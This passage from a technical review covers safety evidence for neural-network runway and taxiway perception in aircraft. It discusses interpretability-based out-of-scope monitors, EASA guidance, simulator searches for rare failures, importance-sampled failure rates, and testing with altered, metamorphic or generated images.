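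That is an impressive result for such a simple check, but a flight system would have to accept or reject each image, and AUROC does not give the error rates of those decisions. If the scores of the good and bad crops were normally distributed with equal variance, then at an AUROC of 0.96, a threshold that rejected 1 percent of the good crops would accept about 44 percent of the bad ones. A threshold that rejected 5 percent of the good crops would accept about 20 percent of the bad ones. The real scores may be distributed differently, but a safety case would need both error rates.

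The test shows that the atoms can reveal whether the target runway's corners are in the crop. This could be useful in flight, because the first stage of a landing system may crop the wrong part of the image. However, the test's more important limitation is that none of the out-of-scope images was chosen because it showed fog, glare, smoke or an unfamiliar object, so the AUROC is not evidence about these conditions.

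The design also gives some reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar images. Since no atom can count against an image, the monitor can respond to an unusual feature only if that feature makes the runway atoms disappear. Thick fog might do that, but a lorry parked on the threshold might leave most of the runway atoms in place, and a parallel taxiway might activate many of the same atoms as a runway. The procedure also describes an unfamiliar scene with the closest atoms it has, however badly they fit. The classifier does not use the size of the misfit, which could be a useful warning.

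Valentin and colleagues present the monitor as a supplement to conventional detectors of OOD images. Its advantage is that it can report which features are missing. After a rejected approach, an engineer could learn that the network had detected the tarmac edges but no threshold markings, which is more informative than a single number for how unusual the image was.

### Does EASA ask for this evidence?

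Valentin and colleagues connect their work to objectives HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05 in EASA's 2024 guidance. They argue that the guidance requires systems to monitor their internal "situation representation", and they treat the network's embeddings as a proxy for it. The wording of the guidance does not fit this reading well.

Under HF-01, a system should be able to "build its own individual situation representation". EASA uses this phrase for the machine equivalent of a pilot's situation awareness, and chose it to avoid personifying AI. The system should combine and process information about the state of the environment, itself and its user to project what will happen in the near future. To comply, a developer should make sure that the system has access to the relevant parameters for long enough and enough computing power to process them in time.

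Under HF-03, the system should support situation awareness that it shares with the person, and should be able to change its picture of the situation if the person asks. HF-05 concerns recognising when a person's strategy in a complex situation could be improved, and proposing a better one. Neither objective refers to the internal layers of a neural network.

The 256 patch embeddings from one runway crop contain no information about the pilot, and the readout does not project the aircraft's future state. The position that the landing system calculates could be one entry in a situation representation, along with fuel, weather and the pilot's workload, and the embeddings would then be an intermediate step in producing that entry.

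HF-01 and HF-03 also apply to a different class of system, Level 2B, in which a person and an AI system collaborate and can renegotiate who does what. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with a single human pilot. EASA puts its example of a visual landing aid in Level 1A, the lowest level, because the aid only gives the pilot information. A developer of such an aid would not have to meet either objective.

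The explainability objectives are a better fit, since they already call for methods that can expose bias and unintended behaviour. EASA acknowledges that its learning assurance process may not make the inner design of a complex network transparent enough. Its landing example uses saliency analysis, which is meant to show whether the network depends on unusual runway markings or on objects beside the runway. A dictionary of atoms could also show this, and might do it better, because it describes the network as a whole rather than the network's response to one image at a time. This kind of evidence therefore has a place in the European process, although EASA does not specifically require it.

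### Features that engineers name in advance

Valentin and colleagues used an algorithm to find the features and then tried to interpret them. Researchers at NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere have instead started with a feature that matters to engineers, such as a shadow on the taxiway, and looked for a representation of it inside the network.

One team used software to derive the TaxiNet rules for features such as shadows and skid marks. The software records the activations of neurons in a late layer for each labelled image, then builds a decision tree that separates images with the feature from those without it. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "if neuron 15 is at most 0.68 and neuron 9 is at most 0.34, the feature is present".

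The team then used its rules to sort a larger set of images. The network's errors were worse in shadow and on dark skid marks, so developers would know which extra images to collect. The labelling also showed that all 450 labelled images were daytime scenes under cloud with good visibility, so the team could not extract any rule for darkness or fog.

The rules can miss images that a safety monitor should catch. TaxiNet is supposed to follow the centreline, so a monitor should reject images without one. In the results that Formica and colleagues reprint, the rule for a missing centreline was always right when it applied, but it applied to only 12 percent of the test images that had no centreline. A monitor based on that rule would have accepted the other 88 percent. They attribute another poor result, for the absence of skid marks, to a rule that only five training images satisfied. Rare features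 are the hardest to learn from a small labelled set, but they are also where engineers most need reliable rules.

Another option is to skip named features and extract rules for the errors themselves. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) did this for TaxiNet, defining an error as an estimate more than 1 metre or 5 degrees wrong. It extracted rules from 5,554 images and used them as a guard on another 11,108. The guard discarded 1,983 of these, or about 18 percent. A taxiing aircraft can usually slow down or stop to wait for a better image, but one on final approach has much less time.

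### Using captions instead of labels

Labelling images is slow, and it is impossible for conditions that nobody has photographed. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the labelling by using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP converts images and text into embeddings, which are similar when a picture and a caption match.

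The researchers fit a linear map, $r(z) = Mz + d$, that converts the embeddings of the network they want to examine into CLIP's. They can then compare the network's representation of an image with any phrase. They write "wheels > ears" if the converted embedding is closer to captions about wheels than to captions about ears. This lets engineers state requirements in ordinary words, for example that wheels should be more strongly present than ears whenever the network classifies an image as "truck". Software can check such a requirement on a set of test images or try to prove it for a whole region of possible inputs.

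A landing system might be required to represent "runway" more strongly than "river" whenever it reports a runway. This could have been a useful test for Daedalean's system, which once mistook a river for a runway. But the test depends on whether CLIP can distinguish a distant runway from a river, and on whether the linear map still works for unfamiliar images. It also wouldn't show that the runway corners are in the right place, because a phrase like "runway" contains no pixel coordinates.

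In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), from the same group, later used this method to find where errors arise in a classifier that sorts everyday photographs into ten classes, such as trucks, ships and frogs. They divided the classifier into an encoder, which produces the embedding, and a final layer, which turns the embedding into an answer. When the classifier was wrong, they converted its embedding and used CLIP to choose the class instead. If CLIP chose correctly, the encoder had probably worked correctly and the fault was in the final layer.

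About 60 percent of the ordinary errors in Hu and colleagues' classifier were in the final layer, meaning that the embedding apparently contained enough information for the right answer. About 40 percent were in the encoder. The out-of-model-scope monitor checks only whether the right features are present, so it would miss any final-layer error. For example, a landing network could find all the features of a runway and still misplace a corner. The proportion may not carry over to landing networks, because locating corners is very different from choosing among ten everyday classes.

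Hu and colleagues also built a runtime check. For each image, it compares every pair of 18 concepts and tests whether the resulting pattern is more like those of past correct answers or past errors. It detected about 80 percent of both ordinary errors and deliberate attacks. That detection rate would help a developer decide which images to examine, but it is far below what a landing system would need from its main protection.

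### Features of aircraft

A network for detecting other aircraft could be examined in a similar way. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a network that identifies 70 families of aircraft in photographs and is right 92.2 percent of the time. A sparse autoencoder does much the same job as K-SVD, but it is itself a small neural network. In this study it converts each embedding $x$, a list of 768 numbers, into 8,192 features $z$, and then rebuilds the embedding as $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

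$$\mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x}, x) + 0.01\,\mathrm{mean}(|z|)$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding. The second penalises active features, so most of them stay close to zero.

The rebuilt embeddings preserved 99.8 percent of the variation in the originals. Some features picked out a recognisable part, such as the struts between a biplane's wings or the windows of an airliner. Others mixed several parts. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and all the patches that activated it most strongly showed Boeing 737s. Another responded to the wing and the area near the engines, but only on Boeing 747s.

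These mixtures matter for unfamiliar aircraft. A reviewer who saw the first feature's strongest examples might label it "landing gear" and expect it to work on a new type of airliner, but the feature may actually detect 737s. If so, the label would be accurate for nearly every image in the dataset but would still lead the reviewer to a wrong prediction about the new airliner.

Sharma set each of eight selected features to zero, rebuilt the embedding and measured how much the network's answer changed. The landing study did not include this step. Sharma compared the results with those from removing random features and from rebuilding the embedding with nothing removed, because rebuilding alone introduces some error. The information behind a prediction was often spread over several features and parts of the image. Removing one feature at a time may therefore underestimate the effect of a group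 of related features, so a landing study would probably have to remove groups as well.

### Do the features hold up in new conditions?

Even perfectly labelled features would be of limited use if the labels became inaccurate in fog. Most of the direct evidence on this problem comes from language models, where researchers train small classifiers called probes to detect a property from a model's internal values. They can train a probe on those values directly or on the features of a sparse autoencoder, then test it on a different kind of data.

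*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that probes built from sparse autoencoder features generalised poorly when the data changed. To test whether spurious features were the cause, the researchers had another AI model rank the eight features in each probe by how spurious they looked from their descriptions, then removed the worst ones. The probes improved, but recovered only a small part of the performance lost when the data changed.

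This result matters for the idea of separating content from style because it suggests that a feature can look appropriate to the task and still respond differently on new data. If landing networks behave the same way, a network that relied only on content atoms could still fail in unfamiliar weather, because the atoms for tarmac edges might stop responding correctly.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered. The features' performance on new datasets varied widely. A few did as well as a probe trained on the original values, but the usual procedure for choosing features could miss them. Valentin and colleagues choose their atoms using images from LARD 2.0, so the atoms that look best on those images may not work best on a real approach.

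Contrary evidence comes from the kind of model used in the landing study. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to several image models, of which DINOv2 performed best. Classifiers were more accurate on out-of-distribution images when they used the autoencoder's features instead of the original embeddings. Without the penalty that keeps most features inactive, the results were similar to those of the original embeddings, so the penalty seems to have caused the improvement.

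That gives reason to hope that atoms would also be more stable than raw embeddings in a landing network. But classifying an image requires less precision than locating a corner to within two pixels, and atoms could be more stable than raw embeddings and still not be stable enough for flight.

Retraining a network after finding a fault may also change how it represents the runway, and the old feature labels may no longer apply. Formica and colleagues trained five versions of a network for classifying lymphoma images, each on a different part of the data, and extracted rules from each. The rules were nearly always right when they applied, but their coverage of the relevant test images ranged from 67 to 90 percent. Valentin and colleagues repeated their measurements on five training runs and obtained similar overall figures, but they have not yet shown that the same atoms reappear. Without that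 evidence, a reviewer might have to inspect the atoms again after every update.

Developers could test the landing atoms in new conditions without waiting for better theory, by using X-Plane to render the same approach in clear air, fog, rain and darkness. They could check whether the atoms labelled "threshold marking" and "tarmac edge" still respond to those features as the weather gets worse, and whether the monitor starts rejecting images before the corner errors become dangerous. If the errors grew while the atoms still looked normal, the atoms would be of little use as safety evidence for those conditions.

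## How are rare failures searched for in simulators?

A flight simulator such as X-Plane can render rain, darkness or a low sun on demand, so developers can search for conditions that make a network fail without having to fly in those conditions. The possible scenes are far too numerous to test them all, so the main problem is choosing which ones to run.

### The search loop

Most methods repeat the same five steps:

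1. Software picks values for a list of parameters, such as the time of day, the type of cloud and the aircraft's starting position.
2. The simulator renders what the camera would record.
3. The network processes the image, the controller acts on its output, and the simulator moves the aircraft. This continues until the run ends.
4. The software scores how close the aircraft came to breaking a safety requirement.
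5. It uses the scores so far to choose the next set of values.

Including the controller shows whether the network's errors add up to a dangerous path. The score should also be more than pass or fail. If an aircraft must stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, a suitable score is

$$\rho = 1.5 - \max_t |e(t)|$$

where $e(t)$ is its distance from the centreline in metres at time $t$. A negative score is a failure. A run that strays by 1.4 m scores 0.1 and a run that strays by 0.2 m scores 1.3. Both are safe, but scenes similar to the first are more likely to contain a failure.

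The simplest way to choose scenes is a grid. Ten values for each of six parameters make a million combinations, which would take almost a year of simulated time at 30 seconds per run. Covering only every pair of values from two different parameters, as EASA asks, takes fewer than 200 runs.

Random sampling draws scenes from a distribution instead of testing every point on a grid. Engineers can write the distribution in a scenario language such as Scenic, which lets them state how parameters depend on each other, for example that it rains only under suitable clouds. The results are easy to interpret because the share of runs that fail estimates how often the network fails under that distribution. But if only one scene in 100,000 causes a failure, a few thousand runs will probably find no failures.

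Optimisation-guided search uses the scores to find failures faster. The cross-entropy method, for instance, runs a batch of scenes, keeps the ones that came closest to failure, shifts its sampling towards them and repeats. However, the search may spend its remaining runs on the first kind of failure it finds.

### Shadows and crossings on a taxiing run

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, an early and unusually complete example, used Scenic and the VerifAI search toolkit to test Boeing's TaxiNet in X-Plane. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without describing its training images, so they did not know in advance where the gaps might be.

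The researchers varied six parameters: the aircraft's sideways offset (up to 8 m), its distance along the runway (up to 2,000 m), its heading (up to 30 degrees off), the type of cloud, the amount of rain, and the time of day (6 am to 6 pm). Each run lasted 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start far from the centreline, they relaxed Boeing's requirement to give it ten seconds to get within 1.5 m of the centreline, after which it had to stay within that distance.

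Failures were easy to find with random runs, but explaining them took more work. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2 percent of the time and left the runway altogether in 9.1 percent of runs.

The researchers first plotted the score against each parameter. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently badly in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. It behaved similarly along most of the runway, but between about 1,350 and 1,500 m it veered off completely. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and in the images the crossing hid the centreline and edge markings.

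At 2 pm, TaxiNet did worse under a clear sky than under dark cloud, although the runway was bright and easy to see. When the researchers compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the view shortly after noon and was much fainter under cloud. They then simulated a cloudless day with and without shadows. Performance fluctuated through the afternoon only in the run with shadows.

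Only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs, which is strong evidence that they were a cause of the failures. To find which component caused the failures, the researchers also reran them with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the controller was not the cause.

They then retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the training set the same size.

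| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the parameters | 83% | 0.6% |
| Random scenes, with more near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the crossing was harder to fix. Even with extra images of it, the aircraft typically strayed several metres there, and the network performed worse on the rest of the runway than those trained on the other two new sets. The researchers also tried adding 20 percent more images to the training set of random scenes. Adding more random scenes raised the network's success rate from 82 to 85 percent, but adding only images of the crossing lowered it to 73 percent. A developer who retrains a network to fix a rare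 failure therefore has to test it again in ordinary conditions.

The new training images and the test runs came from the same simulated runway and the same six parameters, so the results do not show how well the retrained network would work at another airport or in snow. TaxiNet was only a prototype, but a 14 percent failure rate is still far too high, as the researchers acknowledge.

### The most likely path to failure

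In the TaxiNet runs, the software chose the conditions once, at the start. Adaptive stress testing instead chooses a disturbance at every step and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in failure. Researchers applied it to airborne collision avoidance in 2015. It uses reinforcement learning, with an algorithm that tries to collect as much reward as possible. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* gives the reward for disturbance $a$ in state $s$ as

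$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system has failed} \\ \log p(a) & \text{if the run continues} \\ -\alpha - \beta\,\mathrm{Dist}(s) & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the assumed probability of the disturbance and $\mathrm{Dist}(s)$ measures how far the system was from failing. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are very large, so the algorithm first learns to cause any kind of failure. After that, it can increase its reward only by making the failure more probable, because adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

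The researchers tested their own small taxiing network, which received one 8 × 16 pixel image per second. It seemed reliable at first, because in 400 ordinary simulated runs the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

The researchers then allowed small changes to the pixels. Searching every possible pattern of 128 pixel changes was infeasible, so they used Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks. Given a limit $\delta$ on how much any pixel may change, Marabou finds a pattern that pushes the steering as far as possible in one direction. The stress test then only had to choose the direction and size of the push each second. It counted a failure when the aircraft drifted more than 10 m from the centreline.

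With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the algorithm found no failure at a limit of 0.027, but at 0.028 it drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. At 0.04, pushing left at every step was enough to cause a failure. At 0.035 it was not, but the algorithm found a failure by turning the aircraft right first and then sharply left. Choosing the most harmful of 5,000 random patterns at each step, at the same limit, never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the centreline.

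The images from the failing run suggested that the network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the researchers replayed the disturbances from different starting points, the aircraft reached the taxiway's edge only if it crossed between dashes. Engineers could address this weakness with more training images or a camera view that always includes a dash.

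The probabilities are much less convincing. In this study, $p(a)$ depends only on the size of the largest pixel change, so Marabou's worst pattern has the same probability under this formula as a harmless random pattern of the same size. Weather seems unlikely to produce the worst pattern and then reverse it at the right second. The formula also ranks the 11-step failure at 0.04 as more likely than the 26-step failure at 0.028, because each extra step multiplies the total by another small probability. The researchers suggested trying skid marks and puddles next, which would make the results easier to relate to real taxiways.

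### What has changed since 2020

Adaptive stress testing has since moved beyond research prototypes. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied it and a newer method, diffusion-based failure sampling, to a commercial self-driving truck. Both found rare failures where plain random testing found none. The newer method needed more computing but found more varied and more probable failures. The result suggests that guided search can still be useful when a system is good enough that random tests find no failures, although a motorway is very different from a final approach.

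Rasul and Yoon (2026), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes*, search for better ways to retrain a network that finds helipads for a landing drone. Their software adjusts how strongly training varies the size and brightness of the helipad images. For each setting it tries, it retrains the network, simulates a fixed number of landings and counts the successes. A statistical model then predicts the result $\mu$ of every untried setting, with an uncertainty $\sigma$, and the software next tries the setting with the highest $\mu + \kappa\sigma$. A larger $\kappa$ favours settings whose results are more uncertain. The method improved landing performance in the simulator. Scoring by landings is sensible because a better detection score does not always mean better landings, but Rasul and Yoon warn that tuning this way can overfit the network to the scenarios used.

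Repeated simulation can also show how a fix changes the remaining failures. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025) tested three versions of a drone landing system in 150 scenarios. Successful landings rose from one version to the next, from 25 to 42 to 84 percent. Between the first and last versions, collisions fell from 71 to 3 percent of flights, but poor landings rose from 4 to 13 percent, perhaps partly because more drones got far enough to attempt a landing.

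### Generating scenarios from the ODD

Other researchers generate test scenes directly from the ODD. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) propose writing the ODD as a table, a format that suits software.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a description to find what earlier tests missed. The software divides the ODD into cells and removes combinations of conditions that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. For a landing network, a low sun due north of a runway in southern Europe would be impossible. The software then lists every remaining cell without a test. Engineers write new scenarios for those cells and repeat the process until every remaining cell has a test.

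The team tried this on a collision avoidance system that receives numbers instead of images. Two rules cut 192,000 cells to 76,416. One removed cells where the altitude difference was too large for the aircraft to close in the time available, and the other removed cells where the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. An existing collection of 1.97 million data points covered only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.6 percent. The collection was not designed for coverage, but it shows that the number of tests may be a poor measure of their variety.

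The team cut the full table from about 55 million cells to the starting 192,000, mostly by fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the system's previous advice. A version for real use would need to restore those cells. Stefani and colleagues also describe full coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Language models can also write scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI agents that propose edge cases from a structured description of the environment, the system and its requirements. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) uses an agent that consults reports of real drone incidents before drafting a scenario, which a person then checks. Incident reports are a promising source because they describe events that somebody did not expect. An agent working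 only from the operational design domain (ODD) is more likely to combine conditions that the engineers had already listed.

### From failures to a failure rate

A guided search finds failures far more often than an aircraft would meet them, so the share of its runs that fail is not a failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this. If $p(x)$ is the probability of scene $x$ in service and $q(x)$ is the probability that the tester chose it, the estimated failure rate over $n$ runs is

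$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} f(x_i)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 if it did not. Scenes that the tester chose too often count for less.

Suppose strong glare affects one approach in 1,000. An engineer simulates 400 approaches, half of them with glare. The network fails on 20 of the 200 with glare and on none of the others. Each glare run is weighted by the real frequency of glare divided by its simulated frequency, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 20 × 0.002/400 = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 approaches.

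The estimate depends directly on the assumed frequency of glare. If glare actually occurs in one approach in 100, the same 400 runs give an estimate ten times higher. The estimate is also less certain than it looks. Each run without glare has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would have raised the estimate from 0.0001 to about 0.005. The 200 successful runs without glare show only that the failure rate in those conditions is probably below 1.5 percent, so they cannot rule out an overall failure rate of 0.005.

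In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used a more elaborate search to test Xwing's runway detector in X-Plane. They varied the descent angle and the distance to the runway, and counted a missed runway as a failure. After each round, the software updated a statistical model that predicts in which scenes the detector will fail. It then chose three more scenes to test: one where the model was least certain, one near the predicted border between success and failure, and one where the model predicted failure.

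Of 999 runs, 571 failed, whereas random sampling would have produced about six failures. After weighting, the estimated failure probability was 0.0058, the figure in Durand and colleagues' certification example. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's estimates were within 1 percent of the correct value.

The runway detector's true failure rate is unknown, and Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution. They assumed that descent angles average 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. For example, if a detector failed on every approach steeper than 4.5 degrees and on no others, its failure rate would be 0.13 percent under that assumption. If the standard deviation were really 0.6 degrees, the rate would be 0.62 percent, almost five times as high. Flight records can establish the distribution of descent angles fairly well.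 The frequency of smoke, dirty lenses or unusual ground markings is much harder to estimate, and errors in these estimates matter most when failures are rare.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) observes that statistical work on self-driving cars usually covers particular scenarios rather than the whole operational design domain, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs. Without those weights, a list of failures is useful for debugging but cannot support a claim about how often the system will fail.

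### What a search can miss

A search can only test scenes that its parameters and scenery can produce. The TaxiNet study found the runway crossing because the simulated airport happened to have one. A search over the same six parameters could not have found the river and two bridges that Daedalean's system mistook for a runway.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, simulated aircraft taxied safely from all nine starting positions, but the paper notes that this does not guarantee safety because it leaves other trajectories untested. With independent random runs, an engineer could calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, but that calculation does not work for a guided search, where each scene depends on the results of earlier ones. A thousand runs without a failure might mean that the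 network is robust, or that the search missed the scenes where it fails. The result can also depend on how large a change is tested. The stress test of the taxiing network would have found no failures if it had stopped at pixel changes of 0.027.

### Do simulated failures happen in flight?

Failures found in a simulator may be artefacts of its graphics, and real failures may never appear in it. In Bougacha and colleagues' tests, changing only the renderer caused errors. The TaxiNet researchers noticed that X-Plane seemed to show no rain until the rain setting reached about 25 percent, so a search that included lower settings would have recorded successes in "light rain" on dry scenes.

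Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PASS*, which presents a simulator for landing in very poor visibility, that realistic rendering does not establish that errors measured in simulation also apply to real images. They propose a measure of how well simulated and real images correspond. A general-purpose vision model converts both into embeddings, and the software checks whether a simulated desert airport, for example, is closer to real desert airports than to coastal, mountainous or urban ones. It does this separately for each stage of the approach.

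This measure could expose a badly inaccurate simulator, but a simulator that passes provides only weak evidence about failures. An image can clearly belong to a desert airport and still lack the glare that would mislead a corner detector. Zhu and colleagues do not present the measure as a safety threshold, and they note that running the same perception system on real and simulated images gives more direct evidence.

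*FalconWing* (2025) compared real and simulated landings of a very light indoor aircraft. Its vision-based controller landed successfully in eight of ten real attempts, and in all ten when the researchers replayed them in their simulator from the same starting states. In both failures, the aircraft had started with its nose steeply down and the analogue video had flickered. The simulator apparently did not reproduce whatever caused the failures, and the flicker is an obvious candidate. Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap between simulation and reality, and the errors of a model aircraft indoors may have little in common with those of an airliner in haze.

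There is less evidence for full-size aircraft. Neither of the 2020 taxiing studies tested its failures on a real aircraft. The shadow failure is plausible because real aircraft cast shadows too, but the pixel patterns from Marabou are much less plausible. Problems can also come to light after a system is certified. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that in-service monitoring revealed a number of problems with the existing collision avoidance system, including unwanted alerts caused by a mismatch between its logic and the way controllers organise traffic.

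*Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, by NASA's Brat, describes a series of test sets increasingly different from the training images. Brat's group expected images in service to differ from those used in training, so they measured where performance fell across the series. If the sets included real flight images, a developer could estimate how far to trust the simulator's results.

Moss and colleagues suggest choosing a representative sample of simulated scenes that are safe to fly, flying them, and comparing the detector's outputs in the simulator and in flight. If the outputs matched on 30 independent approaches, the true rate of disagreement would probably be below 10 percent. That would be useful evidence for ordinary approaches, but the comparison would exclude scenes too dangerous to fly, which are among those for which developers most need a simulator.

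## Can altered or generated images stand in for rare conditions?

Developers can also create rare scenes without a full simulator by altering images they already have. If the original is a real photograph, much of the altered image is still real. If the change leaves the runway where it was, the corner labels are still correct and can be reused.

### Standard corruptions

Corruptions are ready-made filters that add effects such as fog, blur or noise at several strengths. Dario and colleagues chose brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and Gaussian noise from a set that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed for everyday photographs. They applied each of the five at three strengths to 2,212 synthetic images, producing 33,180 altered images of the same 79 runways. Some imitate weather or lighting, and others imitate a noisy or badly calibrated camera.

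The filters do not move the runway, so the corner labels and the aircraft's recorded position and attitude remain correct. Dario and colleagues were testing in-flight monitors and wanted images that a check of position and attitude could not reject.

An engineer who applies an alteration at several strengths can see whether accuracy declines gradually or collapses. But at some strength the original label is no longer the right answer. In fog thick enough to hide the runway, its corners are still at the same pixels, but a network that reports them confidently is guessing. The tester has to decide at what strength the expected answer changes from four corners to "no runway visible".

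Realism is a bigger problem. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A standard physical model of a foggy pixel is

$$I = TC + (1-T)A, \qquad T = e^{-\beta d}$$

where $C$ is the clean pixel, $A$ is the colour of the fog, $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. *IG-Diff* (2026), a paper on restoring night images, uses a version that also adds streaks of rain to the clean image. Suppose the visibility is 5 km, which by one convention means that $T$ is 0.05 at that distance. If the near end of a runway is 2 km away, it keeps about 30 percent of its contrast. The far end, 3 km beyond it, keeps only 5 percent.

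The standard fog filter doesn't account for distance, because everyday photographs come without depth measurements. It can therefore leave the near and far corners of a runway about equally visible, whereas real fog would obscure the far corners more. A filter for landing images should be able to account for distance, since the aircraft's position and the runway survey together give the distance to every point on the runway.

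Corrupting each image independently is also a poor way to test for errors that persist through an approach. A raindrop on the lens may stay in the same place for many frames and push every estimate in the same direction. If the tester instead adds new random noise to each image, the resulting errors mostly average out when the landing system smooths its estimates.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks whether two outputs are consistent with each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to either. *DeepEvolution* (2019) illustrates this with the sine function. A programmer may not know the sine of 0.7 but does know that $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$, so a program that gives different answers for the two inputs must contain an error. For a vision network $f$, Weihl, Wehbe and Wąsowski (2024), in *NeRF-To-Real Tester*, write the relation as

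$$f(g_I(i)) = g_O(f(i))$$

where $g_I$ changes the image $i$ and $g_O$ is the change that should follow in the output. For added haze, $g_O$ does nothing, because the corners should stay put. If the tester cuts 20 pixels off the left side of the image, every corner should move 20 pixels to the left.

Mirroring a runway image provides another test. Suppose the image is 1,024 pixels wide, and the network places the near left corner at horizontal position 400 and the near right corner at 520. In the mirrored image, the left corner should be at 1,024 − 520 = 504 and the right corner at 1,024 − 400 = 624. If the network reports 504 and 631, the right corner is 7 pixels from the position implied by the first image. The network must therefore be wrong by at least 3.5 pixels in one of the two images, although the test does not show which. That is well above the two pixels at which Valentin and colleagues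 start to worry about distant runways.

This method works on unlabelled video, which airlines could collect in much larger quantities than labelled images. But a network can pass by making the same mistake on both images, such as placing all four runway corners on a parallel taxiway in the original and the hazy version. A network might also fail only because the altered image is unrealistic. For example, mirroring reverses the painted runway numbers, which could cause a network that reads them to fail.

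*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a road-driving test that changed the weather in a picture, on the assumption that the network's output should stay the same. That assumption is debatable for a car, since a good driver may steer differently on a wet road. It is safer for landing, because an aircraft's position at a given moment does not depend on how the weather looks.

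Weihl and colleagues changed the viewpoint instead of the weather, using neural radiance fields, which learn a three-dimensional scene from ordinary photographs and can then render it from new positions. They trained one on each of ten scenes, five of underwater walls and five of vehicles as an inspection drone might see them, with about 300 to 530 photographs per scene. They then moved and tilted the virtual camera and checked eight vision components for inconsistent outputs. One classifier labelled a new view "trash can" with 53 percent confidence.

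For comparison, the team also altered the real photographs by changing the brightness or adding a patch of noise or several black patches. The new viewpoints typically exposed more problems than these simple alterations on two of five measures of consistency, and on a third only at the strictest threshold. This advantage is modest given that the method needs about an hour and a half of training per scene.

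Weihl and colleagues checked realism by rendering each scene from the same positions as the real photographs, then comparing the renderings with the photographs and the components' outputs on each. In 38 of 48 combinations, a standard measure of picture quality had a statistically significant correlation with the consistency of the outputs. Some renderings contained blurred patches or "ghost walls", which could cause failures unrelated to the real scene.

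The same method could perhaps turn video of a normal approach into views from a steep or off-centre approach that would be unsafe to fly. These views would show the same airport in the same weather as the original video, so they would add rare positions but not rare weather.

### Generated weather and objects

Generative models can add snow on the ground, reflections on wet tarmac or a lorry on the runway, which simple filters cannot do convincingly. Little public work seems to have applied them to landing images, so most of the evidence comes from road driving, with one dataset for drones.

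*FlyAwareV2* (2025), a drone dataset, reports that real aerial images in bad weather are extremely hard to obtain, so it alters clear ones. Diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise, produced convincing weather but often changed the structure of the scene, so the labels no longer matched. *FlyAwareV2* therefore uses a model called img2img-turbo, which changes pixels while keeping the layout. *JarvisIR* (2025) builds on the same model to add snow to daytime road images, guided by a short text prompt.

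Another option is to restrict which parts of an image the model may change. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), a road-driving study, uses masks and text prompts to show a white car, a semi truck or a drone in fog, glare, snow or a dust storm. It steers generation towards images on which object detectors fail. On a landing image, an engineer could protect the runway with a mask and cover the surrounding fields with snow. The runway corner labels would certainly remain correct, but the network might find the runway by the seam around the mask and score better than it would in real snow.

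A third method starts with matched pairs of images. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) uses a driving simulator to replay the same traffic in clear weather and again in fog, in rain and at night. A diffusion model then makes the images look more realistic and adds snow, which the simulator lacks. The researchers blend the model's output with the original image.

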